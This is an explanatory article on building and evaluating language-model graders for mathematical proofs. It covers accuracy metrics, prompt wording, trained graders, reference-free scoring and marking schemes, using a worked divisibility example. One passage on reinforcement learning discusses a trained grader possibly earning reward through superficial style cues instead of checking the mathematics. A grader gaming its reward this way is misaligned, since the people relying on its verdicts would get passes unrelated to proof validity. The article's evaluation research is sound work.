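# Designing a grader for mathematical proofs: marking schemes, reference solutions, step checks and repeated grading

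## What a proof grader must do and how its mistakes are counted

A proof grader is a language model that reads a mathematical proof written in ordinary prose and returns a verdict or a score. Researchers use graders to measure how well other models prove theorems, to pick the best of several attempts, and to supply a training signal. Papers also call the grader a judge, a verifier or an evaluator.

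Human experts can do the same work, but slowly. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) took more than 500 hours of human labour to label 200 model-written solutions step by step. Proof assistants such as Lean, which check proofs written in a formal language, give far stronger guarantees, but most mathematicians and models write in prose. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, expects natural-language grading to remain the norm until formal tools cover the breadth of research mathematics.

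### Why a correct answer does not establish a proof

Models became good at competition mathematics largely through problems with a short final answer, which a program can compare with the known one. Proof problems have no such answer, so a grader must judge the argument itself. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the first problem of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which asks for a proof that certain digits all exceed a given bound.

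Other problems do have a final answer, but guessing it is often much easier than deriving it, as Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. A model can spot a pattern in small cases and state the right number, but give an argument that does not support it. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual flaws in such arguments: assuming the statement to be proved, testing a few cases instead of proving the claim, adding assumptions to the problem, and citing false theorems that sound plausible. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of graders on university-level proofs, starts from the same observation about shortcuts and invented premises.

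*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models reach the right final answer with an invalid proof. The problems came from MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions, and human judges read the proofs in solutions whose final answer was right. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar accuracy when only the final answer was checked. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by only 8% and o3's by almost 30%. These are 2025 models, and the size of these drops will have changed since.

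A grader also cannot rely on models to flag their own failures. Dekoninck and colleagues examined more than 1,700 incorrect solutions and found an explicit admission of failure in only 114, all but five of them from o3.

### What goes in and what comes out

Every grader receives a problem and a candidate proof. Some also receive extra material, such as a reference solution or a marking scheme. A reference solution is a correct proof of the problem, supplied for comparison. A marking scheme is a problem-specific list of what earns points, what earns none and what loses points; many papers call it a rubric. A checkpoint is an intermediate result that earns points in the scheme.

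A proof grader outputs either a yes-or-no verdict or a whole number from 0 to 7, the scale used by the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). A 7 means a complete proof, a 6 means a proof with negligible defects, and a 0 means no progress. The scores in between record partial credit, which a yes-or-no verdict omits.

Papers use different cut-offs to turn scores into verdicts. Grayzel counts 6 and 7 as a pass. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, count only 7 in their main results. A grader that accepts a proof worth 6 is right under the first rule and wrong under the second, so the two papers' error rates are not directly comparable.

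Three designs recur:

- A holistic grader sees only the problem and the proof. It gives one verdict or score for the whole proof in a single call.
- A grader with a marking scheme or reference solution also works on the whole proof, but it has something to measure the proof against. It can match the argument to checkpoints or look for places where the argument contradicts a known solution.
- A step-level grader splits the proof into steps and judges each one. It then derives the verdict from those judgements, and under the strict rule that Pandit and colleagues apply, one wrong step makes the whole proof wrong.

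### A running example

Among any $n+1$ different whole numbers from 1 to $2n$, one divides another. For instance, when $n=3$, the numbers 3, 4, 5 and 6 include 3, which divides 6.

The reference solution writes each number as a power of 2 times an odd number, so that 12 becomes $4 \times 3$. The odd part of a number up to $2n$ must be one of $1, 3, 5, \ldots, 2n-1$, which leaves only $n$ possibilities. Since there are $n+1$ numbers, two of them share an odd part. Those two differ only in their power of 2, so the smaller divides the larger.

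The marking scheme follows this route, giving 2 points for the factorisation, 2 for counting the odd parts, 2 for the pigeonhole step (there are more numbers than odd parts, so two numbers must have the same odd part) and 1 for the conclusion.

Three candidate proofs instead use induction on $n$. All three check $n=1$, where the only selection is 1 and 2, then assume the claim for $n$ and consider $n+2$ numbers from 1 to $2n+2$. If the selection contains at most one of $2n+1$ and $2n+2$, then at least $n+1$ of its numbers lie between 1 and $2n$, and the induction hypothesis gives the pair. The proofs differ in how they handle a selection that contains both.

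Candidate A starts with the case where the selection also contains $n+1$, which is immediate because $n+1$ divides $2n+2$. Otherwise, it adds $n+1$ to the other $n$ numbers, giving $n+1$ different numbers from 1 to $2n$. By hypothesis, one of these divides another. The added number cannot be the divisor, because its next multiple, $2n+2$, is out of range. If it is the multiple, its divisor also divides $2n+2$, which is in the selection. If it is neither, both numbers in the pair were already in the selection. Candidate A is valid, and it is an alternative proof, which in the following sections means a correct proof by a different route from the reference solution. It never mentions powers of 2 or odd parts, so someone who applied the marking scheme literally would give it almost no marks.

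Candidate B is the same text with one change. When the selection lacks $n+1$, B applies the hypothesis to the other $n$ numbers alone, although the hypothesis needs $n+1$. With $n=3$ and the selection 2, 3, 5, 7, 8, candidate B asserts that one of 2, 3 and 5 divides another, which is false. (The theorem survives, since 2 divides 8. Candidate A finds that pair by adding 4, noticing that 2 divides 4, and passing to 8.)

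Candidate C omits the case where the selection contains both $2n+1$ and $2n+2$. It correctly handles selections that contain at most one of them, then declares the claim proved for $n+1$. Every statement before that declaration is true.

So A deserves full marks, and B and C are flawed. All three end with the same true sentence.

### The main test sets

To find out how often a grader goes wrong, researchers run it on proofs that people have already graded. Five collections supply most of the numbers in the literature:

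- ProofBench, from Ma and colleagues, has 435 model-written proofs of 145 competition problems, with expert scores from 0 to 7.
- The Open Proof Corpus, from Dekoninck and colleagues, has 5,062 proofs of 1,010 problems with human labels of correct or incorrect; 43% are correct.
- MathArena publishes model solutions to recent contests, including IMO and USAMO 2025, with human scores from 0 to 7.
- IMO-GradingBench, from Luong and colleagues, has 1,000 proofs of olympiad-level problems with human scores from 0 to 7, which they also reduce to four labels worth 7, 6, 1 and 0.
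- Hard2Verify, from Pandit and colleagues, has 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems, cut into 1,860 steps with a human label on each.

All the measures below treat the human grade as the truth, though human graders make mistakes too.

### Two kinds of mistake

A false acceptance is a flawed proof that the grader passes as correct, as when it accepts candidate B or C. A false rejection is a correct proof that the grader fails, as when it rejects candidate A. Each has its own rate, with its own denominator, and three shares summarise a yes-or-no grader:

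| Term | What it measures | Other names in papers |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of correct proofs | accepted correct proofs ÷ all correct proofs | recall, true positive rate |
| Error recall | rejected flawed proofs ÷ all flawed proofs | true negative rate |
| Precision | accepted correct proofs ÷ all accepted proofs | precision |

The false rejection rate is 1 minus the first share, and the false acceptance rate is 1 minus the second.

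In most papers, "recall" means the share of correct proofs that a grader accepts, so "99% recall" doesn't mean that the grader caught 99% of errors. A grader that passes every proof has perfect recall and catches no errors. Naik and colleagues instead treat finding an error as the positive result, so their "false positive" is a correct proof rejected and their "false negative" is a flawed proof accepted. These terms have the opposite meanings in papers that count correct proofs as positives.

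The simplest measure of a grader is how often it agrees with human verdicts, but this measure is easy to inflate. Grayzel found that a grader that fails every proof without reading it agrees with the human verdict 65.9% of the time on the full IMO-GradingBench, because only about 34% of the proofs score 6 or more.

Balanced measures avoid this by giving correct and flawed proofs equal weight, however many there are of each. Write $a$ for acceptance of correct proofs and $e$ for error recall. Balanced accuracy is their ordinary average, $(a+e)/2$, and a grader that fails everything gets 50%. Balanced F1 is their harmonic mean:

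$$\text{balanced F1} = \frac{2ae}{a+e}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers, so a grader that misses most errors scores low even if it accepts every correct proof. In October 2025, Pandit and colleagues reported that GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 58.9% on whole solutions in Hard2Verify, slightly better than chance, but a balanced F1 of 33.6%. Solving the two formulas together gives rates of roughly 98% and 20%. Pandit and colleagues also found that weak graders mark nearly everything correct, which implies that GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the correct solutions and caught about 20% of the flawed ones.

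Newer models do much better. In April 2026, Naik and colleagues reported balanced accuracies from 76.6% for the open model Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged over three test sets and three prompts.

Balanced F1 differs from ordinary F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision and the share of correct proofs accepted. Unlike balanced F1, ordinary F1 depends on how many of the test proofs are correct, because precision does. Some papers, including the one that introduced the step-checking benchmark ProcessBench, call balanced F1 simply "F1".

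### Why precision falls when correct proofs are rare

Users of a grader usually want to know how far to trust a proof it has accepted. Precision, the share of accepted proofs that are correct, measures this, but the two error rates alone do not determine it.

Let $\pi$ be the share of correct proofs among the $N$ proofs to be graded. There are $\pi N$ correct proofs, and the grader accepts $a\pi N$ of them. There are $(1-\pi)N$ flawed proofs, and it lets through $(1-e)(1-\pi)N$. Dividing the correct acceptances by all acceptances, $N$ cancels:

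$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1-\pi)(1-e)}$$

If a grader accepts 90% of correct proofs and rejects 90% of flawed ones, its precision is 90% when half the proofs are correct. Suppose the same grader marks 1,000 attempts at hard problems, of which only 50 are correct. It accepts 45 of the correct proofs and 95 of the 950 flawed ones. Its precision is then 45/140, or 32%, so about two in three accepted proofs are wrong.

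When correct proofs are scarce, precision depends almost entirely on error recall. With the same numbers, if the grader accepted every correct proof, precision would rise only to 50/145, or 34%. If it still accepted 90% of correct proofs but rejected 99% of flawed ones, precision would rise to 83%.

The formula can also be solved for error recall, which many papers leave out even though they report precision and recall. In Grayzel's August 2026 results on IMO-GradingBench, the open model Gemma-4-31B, grading with a reference solution, had a precision of 0.640 and accepted 95.3% of the 341 correct proofs, or 325. Since those were 64% of its acceptances, it must have accepted about 508 proofs in all, including about 183 of the 659 flawed ones, which gives an error recall of about 72%. The same calculation for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had a precision of 0.815 and accepted 81.2% of correct proofs,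 gives an error recall of about 90%.

If only 5% of the proofs were correct and these rates stayed the same, Gemma's precision would drop to 15% and DeepSeek's to 31%. The rates would probably change, since harder problems bring different flawed proofs, but precision would still fall.

In *Scaling Generative Verifiers* (2025), Mahdavi and colleagues tested the small open model Qwen3-30B-A3B on 204 competition proofs, mostly from MathArena, few of which were correct. With a general-purpose prompt and a majority vote over five gradings, the model accepted 99.89% of the correct proofs, but its precision was only 18.28%. Since it accepted nearly all the correct proofs, they can have made up no more than about 18% of the set. A grader that accepts every proof has a precision equal to $\pi$, the share of proofs that are correct, so the model may have done little better than accepting everything.

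Precision can be even lower on research problems. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Gemini-based system on 700 conjectures listed as open in a public database of Paul Erdős's problems. A natural-language grader filtered the candidate solutions before human experts reviewed them. The system put forward 212 candidates, and mathematicians could determine whether 200 of them were correct, according to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, an account from DeepLearning.AI. Feng, Trinh and colleagues report that 63 were technically correct (31.5% of the 200) and 13 meaningfully addressed the intended problem (6.5%). The drop from 63 to 13 is a separate difficulty from bad logic, because a proof can be sound without addressing the intended problem.

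### Measuring scores from 0 to 7

For graders that return a score, the mistakes have sizes as well as directions. Let $y_i$ be the expert's score for proof $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ the grader's. Over $n$ proofs,

$$\text{mean absolute error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\hat{y}_i - y_i|, \qquad \text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{y}_i - y_i)$$

Mean absolute error is the average size of the grader's errors, in points. Bias is the average error with its sign kept, so a positive value means the grader is too generous on average and a negative value means it is too harsh. Ma and colleagues compute both for each problem and then average over problems.

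A bias near zero is weak evidence of accuracy, because opposite errors cancel. Suppose an expert gives candidates A, B and C scores of 7, 3 and 2, and a grader gives them 3, 5 and 4. The errors are −4, +2 and +2, so the bias is zero but the mean absolute error is 2.67 points. The grader scored the valid alternative proof too low and both flawed proofs too high. Milder cases occur in practice. The best single-call grader in Ma and colleagues' 2025 tests, built on o3, had a bias of −0.008 but was still off by 0.964 points on average.

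Mean absolute error has a blind spot of its own. If most proofs deserve 0, a grader that always answers 0 will have a small one. Quadratic weighted kappa corrects for this by comparing the grader's disagreement with the expert to the disagreement that chance would produce. With $K$ possible grades,

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}, \qquad D = \sum_{g,h} \left(\frac{g-h}{K-1}\right)^2 P_{gh}$$

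Here $P_{gh}$ is the share of proofs to which the expert gives grade $g$ and the grader gives grade $h$. The observed disagreement uses the actual shares. The chance disagreement uses the shares expected if the expert and the grader each kept their own mix of grades but assigned them at random. The squared factor gives large misses more weight. On the eight-grade scale, a one-point miss has weight 1/49 and a seven-point miss has weight 1. Perfect agreement gives $\kappa = 1$, and a grader that always gives the same score gets 0. With only two grades, the formula reduces to Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected agreement that Grayzel reports for pass/fail verdicts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with the human verdicts 87.3% of the time, compared with about 55% expected by chance, and its kappa was 0.717.

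Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) warn in *RefGrader* that when one grade dominates, kappa may be low even though raw agreement is high, because agreement by chance is also high. Suppose an expert gives 98 of 100 proofs a 0 and the other two a 7, while the grader gives a 7 to two different proofs and a 0 to the rest. They agree on 96 of the 100, but kappa is −0.02. For many purposes kappa is the better guide in this case, because the grader identified neither of the correct proofs.

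Simpler tolerance measures fail in the opposite way, because they can favor a grader that ignores the proofs. On Mahdavi and colleagues' MathArena sample, even after some of the zero grades were removed, always guessing the most common grade came within one point of the human score 56% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, grading in a single call without reference solutions, did so 32% of the time. Yet the constant guess has a kappa of zero, compared with 0.359 for Gemini, so they report several measures and don't rely on any one alone.

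## Asking for one grade for the whole proof

A holistic grader is given only the problem, the proof and general instructions that stay the same for every problem. Nobody has to write a solution or a marking scheme first, so the grader can be used on problems nobody has solved yet.

Many of these prompts tell the model to read the proof step by step. The grader is still holistic, because the model alone decides how its findings about single steps add up to a verdict. For example, it may treat an unproved claim as minor or as fatal, whereas a step-level grader would settle this with a rule set outside the model.

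### The wording of the prompt sets the strictness

In *Scaling Generative Verifiers* (November 2025), Mahdavi and colleagues compared three prompts. Each contains only general instructions, the problem and the proof, and results in a yes-or-no grade.

- The General Summary prompt, adapted from ProcessBench, has the model check each step in order, stop at the first error and give its judgement. It does not define what counts as an error.
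- The OPC prompt, from the Open Proof Corpus, counts a proof as correct if it would earn at least 5 points out of 7. It forgives small slips, such as an edge case that is easy to settle, but fails proofs that leave out long calculations, generalise from a pattern or cite obscure theorems.
- The GIMO prompt, taken from an olympiad-solving agent built on Gemini, accepts a proof only if every step is rigorously justified.

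Under the GIMO prompt, the model must not correct errors or fill gaps. It classifies each issue as a critical error or a justification gap. A critical error breaks the chain of logic, such as a miscalculation or an invalid inference. The model then skips whatever depends on the error but still checks independent parts, such as the other cases in a case analysis. A justification gap is a step whose conclusion may be true but whose argument is incomplete, so the model treats the conclusion as true and continues checking. The class determines how the model continues but has little bearing on the verdict, which can only be yes or no, because under the prompt's opening rule either kind of issue should fail the proof.

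Mahdavi and colleagues ran all three prompts on their 204 competition proofs, again with a majority vote over five gradings. The last column below is calculated from the other two. A grader that has precision $p$ and accepts a fraction $a$ of correct proofs also accepts $100\,a(1-p)/p$ flawed proofs for every 100 correct proofs in the set.

| Model | Prompt | Precision | Acceptance of correct proofs | Flawed proofs accepted per 100 correct proofs in the set |
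|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | General Summary | 18.3% | 99.9% | 447 |
| Qwen3-30B | OPC | 22.9% | 100.0% | 337 |
| Qwen3-30B | GIMO | 57.6% | 87.1% | 64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | General Summary | 41.8% | 95.5% | 133 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OPC | 46.3% | 99.2% | 115 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GIMO | 94.1% | 45.1% | 3 |

For Qwen3-30B, switching from the General Summary prompt to GIMO removes about six in seven false acceptances but causes 13 of every 100 correct proofs to be rejected. For GPT-OSS-120B, the same change removes nearly all false acceptances but causes half of the correct proofs to be rejected. A prompt's strictness therefore depends on the model, and a developer who changes the model has to measure it again. Strictness also depends on the proofs being graded. On ProofBench, GPT-OSS-120B with the GIMO prompt accepted only 26% of the correct proofs.

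Changing the prompt's wording can also reduce both kinds of mistake at once. With GPT-OSS-120B, the OPC prompt beat General Summary on both precision and acceptance, and on ProofBench it did so for all three models compared (the third was GLM-4.5-Air). This is probably because the OPC prompt specifies which flaws matter, though the experiment did not isolate that effect.

Newer models are still sensitive to the prompt. In April 2026, Naik and colleagues found that the GIMO prompt lowered the balanced accuracy of every model they tested, by as much as 27.3 points for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. With this prompt, most models accepted almost no incorrect proofs but rejected many more correct ones. Naik and colleagues suggest that checking step by step may make a model miss how the proof as a whole resolves a local inconsistency. That can't be the full explanation, since the General Summary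 prompt also goes step by step and produced very lenient grading in the 2025 tests. The GIMO prompt's ban on filling gaps and its demand for rigour at every step seem more likely causes.

A stricter prompt does not necessarily make the model better at finding the mistake. In one prompt, Naik and colleagues told the model to presume the proof incorrect and reject it on any doubt. With this prompt, GPT-OSS-120B identified the right error in 108 of 140 flawed proofs. Adding criteria did not help much either. When they merged twelve specialised prompts into one long prompt and called the model once, it did about as well as with an ordinary prompt.

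### What one call may do with candidates A, B and C

Naik and colleagues also read flawed proofs that graders had accepted, and found two patterns across all their models. Sometimes the model repeated the flawed reasoning in its own check and approved it. At other times it invented the missing argument and passed the proof without mentioning the gap.

Candidate B could lead to either mistake. The model may restate B's appeal to the induction hypothesis without noticing that there are only $n$ numbers. Or it may notice the shortage, add $n+1$ to the list, finish the argument itself and accept the proof. That repair is the difference between candidates A and B, so B would get credit for A's proof.

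In candidate C, a model that only looks for false statements finds none before the final claim. To catch the flaw, it must check whether the cases cover every selection. Under the OPC prompt, it might also classify the omission as an easily settled edge case, although the missing case contains all the difficulty of the induction.

Candidate A benefits from the design because the grader has no reference solution about odd parts to compare it with, so its unusual route does not count against it. The risk for A is strict wording. A says that a divisor of $n+1$ also divides $2n+2$ without adding the reason, that $n+1$ divides $2n+2$. Most readers would not notice, but a pedantic grader could report a justification gap and fail the proof.

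Two prompts are designed to limit such objections. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes how to train Nvidia's Nemotron models for olympiad problems, includes a prompt for grading without a reference solution. The model first works out from the problem alone which milestones a full solution needs and gives them weights that add up to 7. It must credit other valid approaches and state exactly what fails before calling anything an error. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses as a baseline a single call to GPT-5.5, in which the model must try to fill a gap itself before reporting it. This reverses the GIMO rule. It should protect candidate A, but it also encourages the model to silently make the repair that would save candidate B.

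Graders can also go wrong when the problem contains a mistake. *QEDBENCH* (February 2026) includes tasks that ask for a proof of a false statement. Nearly every frontier grader gave 0.9 out of 1 to solutions that invented algebraic facts to reach the false conclusion. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview also took marks off a solution that had correctly pointed out the error in the problem.

### Training the grader

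Training a grader might make its verdicts depend less on the wording of the prompt. Mahdavi and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Qwen3-30B graded proofs from the Open Proof Corpus and received a reward whenever its verdict matched the human label.

On the 204 competition proofs, training nearly closed the gap between the OPC and GIMO prompts. With the OPC prompt, the grader had been lenient and became stricter. Precision rose from 22.9% to 54.0% and ordinary F1 from 37% to 69%, while acceptance of correct proofs fell from 100% to 94.6%. With the GIMO prompt, which had made it stricter before training, the grader became more lenient. Precision fell from 57.6% to 49.7% and F1 from 69% to 65%, while acceptance of correct proofs rose from 87.1% to 95.8%.

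Mahdavi and colleagues then tested the trained graders on 19 hard competition problems with whole-number answers. For each problem they collected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, so a grader that accepts at random has a precision of 50%. With the OPC prompt, precision was 60.4% before training and 62.6% after, a difference within the noise. The share of solutions with right answers that the grader accepted fell from 67.4% to 17.2%.

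They conclude that training mostly calibrated the grader, adjusting how readily it accepts a proof. They suspect that the grader also learned to recognise the style of bad proofs, such as missing justifications, without getting better at the mathematics.

The paper's own figures allow a further check of the first claim. Right-answer and wrong-answer solutions each make up half the set, so the grader accepted a share $a(1-p)/p$ of the wrong-answer solutions, where $a$ is the share of right-answer solutions it accepted and $p$ is its precision. This comes to 44% before training and 10% after. Training therefore cut the acceptance of right-answer solutions by about 75% and of wrong-answer solutions by about 77%, so the grader became stricter almost regardless of whether the answer was right. The untrained model behaved much like the trained one when given the GIMO prompt, with a precision of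 64.9% and an acceptance rate of 15.5%, so changing the prompt had roughly the same effect as training.

Some of the solutions the trained grader stopped accepting may have been lucky guesses that deserved rejection. That could explain the fall in acceptance, but not why precision stayed flat. More than a third of the solutions it accepted still had wrong final answers, so they were certainly flawed.

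Another possibility is that the grader did learn some mathematics, but only at the level of its training data. The Open Proof Corpus contains easier problems than the 19 in the test, and a model can't apply what it has learned to a hard solution it can't follow. GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model without this training, reached 86% precision on the same 19 problems with the OPC prompt.

The claim about style has weaker support. Mahdavi and colleagues showed that the trained grader could have earned rewards by using shortcuts such as style, but not that it did. On test proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, a small classifier that used only a numerical summary of each text matched the human verdict 75% of the time. A crude rule matched it 65% of the time by accepting a proof only if the problem did not contain the word "triangle" and the text contained a line of three dashes. Models often fail at geometry,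 and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, use those dashes to separate sections. A direct test would be to rewrite the same proof in a different style and see whether the grader's verdict changes.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) later found a similar result for calibration in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, after training two Qwen3.5 models on proofs with deliberately inserted errors. When the 27-billion-parameter model graded from the problem and proof alone, training moved its bias from −3.40 points to +0.21, so it was no longer far too harsh. But its quadratic weighted kappa rose only from −0.11 to 0.06, which is barely better than chance. The models ran without their usual reasoning phase, so these results probably understate what such training can do.

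One possible remedy is to reward the grader's explanation as well as its verdict. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, trained a 35-billion-parameter grader this way. A second model compared each of the grader's reports with an expert's analysis of the same proof and set the reward by how well they agreed. The finished system reached an F1 of 82.1% on held-out proofs, well ahead of GPT-5.5. It also grades each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time, so the result can't be attributed to the new reward alone.

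### Results without a reference

The first results on IMO-GradingBench, from 2025, were poor. Luong and colleagues gave five models only the problem and the proof and asked for one of four labels: correct, almost, partial or incorrect. The labels were about equally common, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The most accurate model, o3, was right 54.0% of the time. The version of Gemini Deep Think that won gold at the 2025 IMO was right 50.2% of the time but had the smallest mean absolute error, at 18.4% of the scale, or about 1.3 points out of 7.

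By April 2026, graders did much better on the same proofs, though they had the easier task of judging whether a proof is fully correct. Naik and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort accepted 5% of the flawed proofs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort accepted 14%. Grayzel does not claim that the results with a reference solution apply to grading without one.

University-level proofs are harder to grade. In July 2026, Kong and colleagues tested eleven models on 888 model-written proofs, again with only the problem and the proof as input. They also checked whether the model's explanation agreed with the expert's. This selection shows the range:

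| Model | Acceptance of correct proofs | Error recall | Error recall if the explanation must also be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Models of similar standing differ widely in how strictly they grade. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted nearly every correct proof but missed more than 60% of the flawed ones, while GPT-5.5 missed about 27% and rejected about one correct proof in five. The last column shows that many correct rejections were made for the wrong reason, including about a quarter of GPT-5.5's.

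These figures are probably worse than a grader would achieve on ordinary coursework, because Kong and colleagues dropped proofs that were easy to judge and kept those on which a smaller model's repeated verdicts disagreed.

Scores from 0 to 7 are also still difficult. Ospanov and colleagues inserted errors into the reference solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems to produce 48 flawed or partly flawed solutions. When given only the problem and proof, the best of 14 models reached a kappa of 0.53 with the experts, compared with 0.76 between two experts grading the same solutions. This gap is large, but small differences between models mean little because the 48 solutions cover only six problems.

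There is less evidence for research mathematics. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested three simpler graders, including a direct prompt, on 21 proofs, 11 of them valid. All three raised pedantic objections to valid proofs. They also repeatedly accepted some of the same invalid ones, and grading a proof again does not help when the grader makes the same mistake every time.

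### Scoring a solution by its consequences

Without a reference solution, one can also test a solution by checking how much it helps a model answer closely related questions. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose this method, which they call consequence-based utility, in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*. They expect a correct solution to a hard question to help more than a wrong one.

The method needs a few neighbouring questions with known answers. A model receives the original question and the candidate solution as a worked example, then attempts each neighbouring question several times. A program compares its answers with the known ones. With $m$ neighbouring questions and $T$ attempts at each, the candidate's score is the share of correct attempts:

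$$U = \frac{1}{mT}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_{jt}$$

Here $v_{jt}$ is 1 if attempt $t$ at question $j$ gives the right answer and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to judge the candidate's reasoning.

In one of their examples, the question is about an algebra built from a symmetry group called $D_8$, and the answer is the number of certain subsets of the group, 11,504. One wrong candidate is based on confusing these subsets with a different kind of object, and its answer is 170. A neighbouring question asks for the same quantity for the group $E_7$, and a model that follows the wrong candidate is likely to repeat the confusion and get this question wrong too.

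Son and colleagues tested consequence-based scoring on research-level problems written by mathematics faculty. Each original problem had one expert solution and nine model-written ones, four correct and five wrong. They compared the method with a holistic grader that rated each solution from 1 to 10, and allowed both 64 runs per solution. With GPT-OSS-120B, the top-ranked solution was correct 76.3% of the time under consequence-based scoring and 67.2% under the holistic grader. The chance that a correct solution outranked a wrong one, with partial credit for ties, was 79.6% under consequence-based scoring and 71.4% under the holistic grader.

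The two methods differed most on the experts' own solutions. The holistic grader scored them above the average wrong solution only 48.6% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the new method. Expert solutions were often terse, and Son and colleagues think holistic graders give too much weight to length and conventional formatting. They also examined 112 wrong solutions that the holistic grader had rated above average and the new method had rated below average. Of these, 71% skipped steps that a reader would need to reconstruct the argument, and 69% contained incorrect reasoning.

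However, the method works only when the neighbouring questions are moderately difficult for the model. If they are too easy, the model answers them correctly whatever example it sees, and if they are too hard, it fails regardless. On a set of easier contest problems, the holistic grader picked a correct solution 93.5% of the time and the consequence-based method 85.6%. Someone also has to supply the neighbouring questions and their answers. Son and colleagues had some success with model-written questions, but checked the answers only by agreement between three models.

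The score also measures how useful a solution is, rather than whether it is a complete proof. For the running example, a neighbouring question might ask how many numbers from 1 to 100 one can choose so that none divides another. The answer is 50, and a model would probably be equally likely to find it whether its example was candidate A, B or C. The method suits hard questions that have related questions with checkable answers, where a wrong idea leads to wrong answers. It is a poor way to find a missing case in an otherwise helpful proof.

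## Giving the grader a marking scheme or a reference solution

If a problem has already been solved, the grader can read that reference solution, or a marking scheme based on it, before marking a new proof. Either document makes most graders more accurate on the 0-to-7 scale, and the marking scheme usually helps more. The evidence is mixed for yes-or-no verdicts, and some models grade worse with the extra material.

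### Writing a marking scheme

Competitions rarely publish their marking schemes. The experts who graded proofs for *MathArena* (2025) wrote their own and tried to keep them close to what the real competition would have used. Writing a scheme takes expert time for every problem, so Ma and colleagues had a language model draft the schemes for the 145 problems in ProofBench.

The model gets the problem and its reference solutions, and must treat the official solution as correct. It then writes three lists, following advice from Evan Chen, who has published marking schemes for an American olympiad:

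- Checkpoints add up to 7 points. At least 4 points go to the main idea and at most 3 to routine work. If there are several known routes to a proof, each route gets its own chain of checkpoints, and a proof scores its best chain rather than the sum.
- Zero-credit items look like progress but earn nothing, such as restating the problem or guessing a result without proving it.
- Deductions are fixed penalties, either one or two points off or a cap on the total. Only the largest one applies, and a slip in notation costs nothing unless it breaks the argument.

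Two experts rated draft marking schemes from 0 (completely wrong) to 3 (as good as an expert marker's). On 18 problems, they preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro's schemes to o3's. In a second round with 36 problems, adding examples of good schemes to the prompt did not help. One expert preferred the scheme written without examples on 13 problems and the one written with examples on 10. The other expert's counts were 17 and 8.

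Experts judged about 85% of the final schemes to be reasonable and of high quality. Their most serious complaint about the drafts was that many gave points for merely stating a lemma or formula. Some drafts also penalised small calculation errors, which the prompt forbids, and most tied partial credit to the steps of the official solution. For example, on one olympiad problem about a bound, the model's scheme divided the points among the official steps, while Chen's scheme gave partial credit for any weaker bound, depending on its strength. Partly for this reason, Ma and colleagues told their human markers to use the schemes as detailed guides rather than checklists.

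### The scheme for USAMO 2025 Problem 2

One published scheme shows how the lists work together. In the problem, $P$ is a polynomial of degree $n$ with real coefficients, no repeated roots and $P(0) \neq 0$. For some $k$ with $1 \le k < n$, every real polynomial of degree $k$ that divides $P$ has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that $P$ has a non-real root.

The reference solution supposes that all the roots are real and reaches a contradiction. The scheme has one checkpoint for each of its four steps:

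1. Reduction (1 point). Keep any $k+1$ of the roots and discard the rest. This leaves $P(x) = (x+r_1)\cdots(x+r_n)$ with $n = k+1$.
2. Pigeonhole (2 points). Let $P_i$ be $P$ without the factor $x + r_i$. It has degree $k$, so one of its coefficients is zero. The first and last coefficients are not zero, which leaves $n-2$ positions. There are $n$ of these polynomials, so two of them, say $P_1$ and $P_2$, have a zero in the same position, $x^m$.
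3. Neighbouring zeros (2 points). Let $Q(x) = (x+r_3)\cdots(x+r_n)$, and let $b_j$ be its coefficient of $x^j$. Since $P_1 = (x+r_2)Q$ and $P_2 = (x+r_1)Q$,
$$r_2 b_m + b_{m-1} = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad r_1 b_m + b_{m-1} = 0.$$
The roots are distinct, so $r_1 \neq r_2$, and subtracting gives $b_m = 0$ and then $b_{m-1} = 0$.
4. Lemma (2 points). A polynomial with two neighbouring zero coefficients cannot have only distinct real roots. By Rolle's theorem, a root of the derivative lies between any two real roots, so every derivative of $Q$ would also have only distinct real roots. But after $m-1$ derivatives, the two zeros have become the constant and linear coefficients, which makes 0 a double root.

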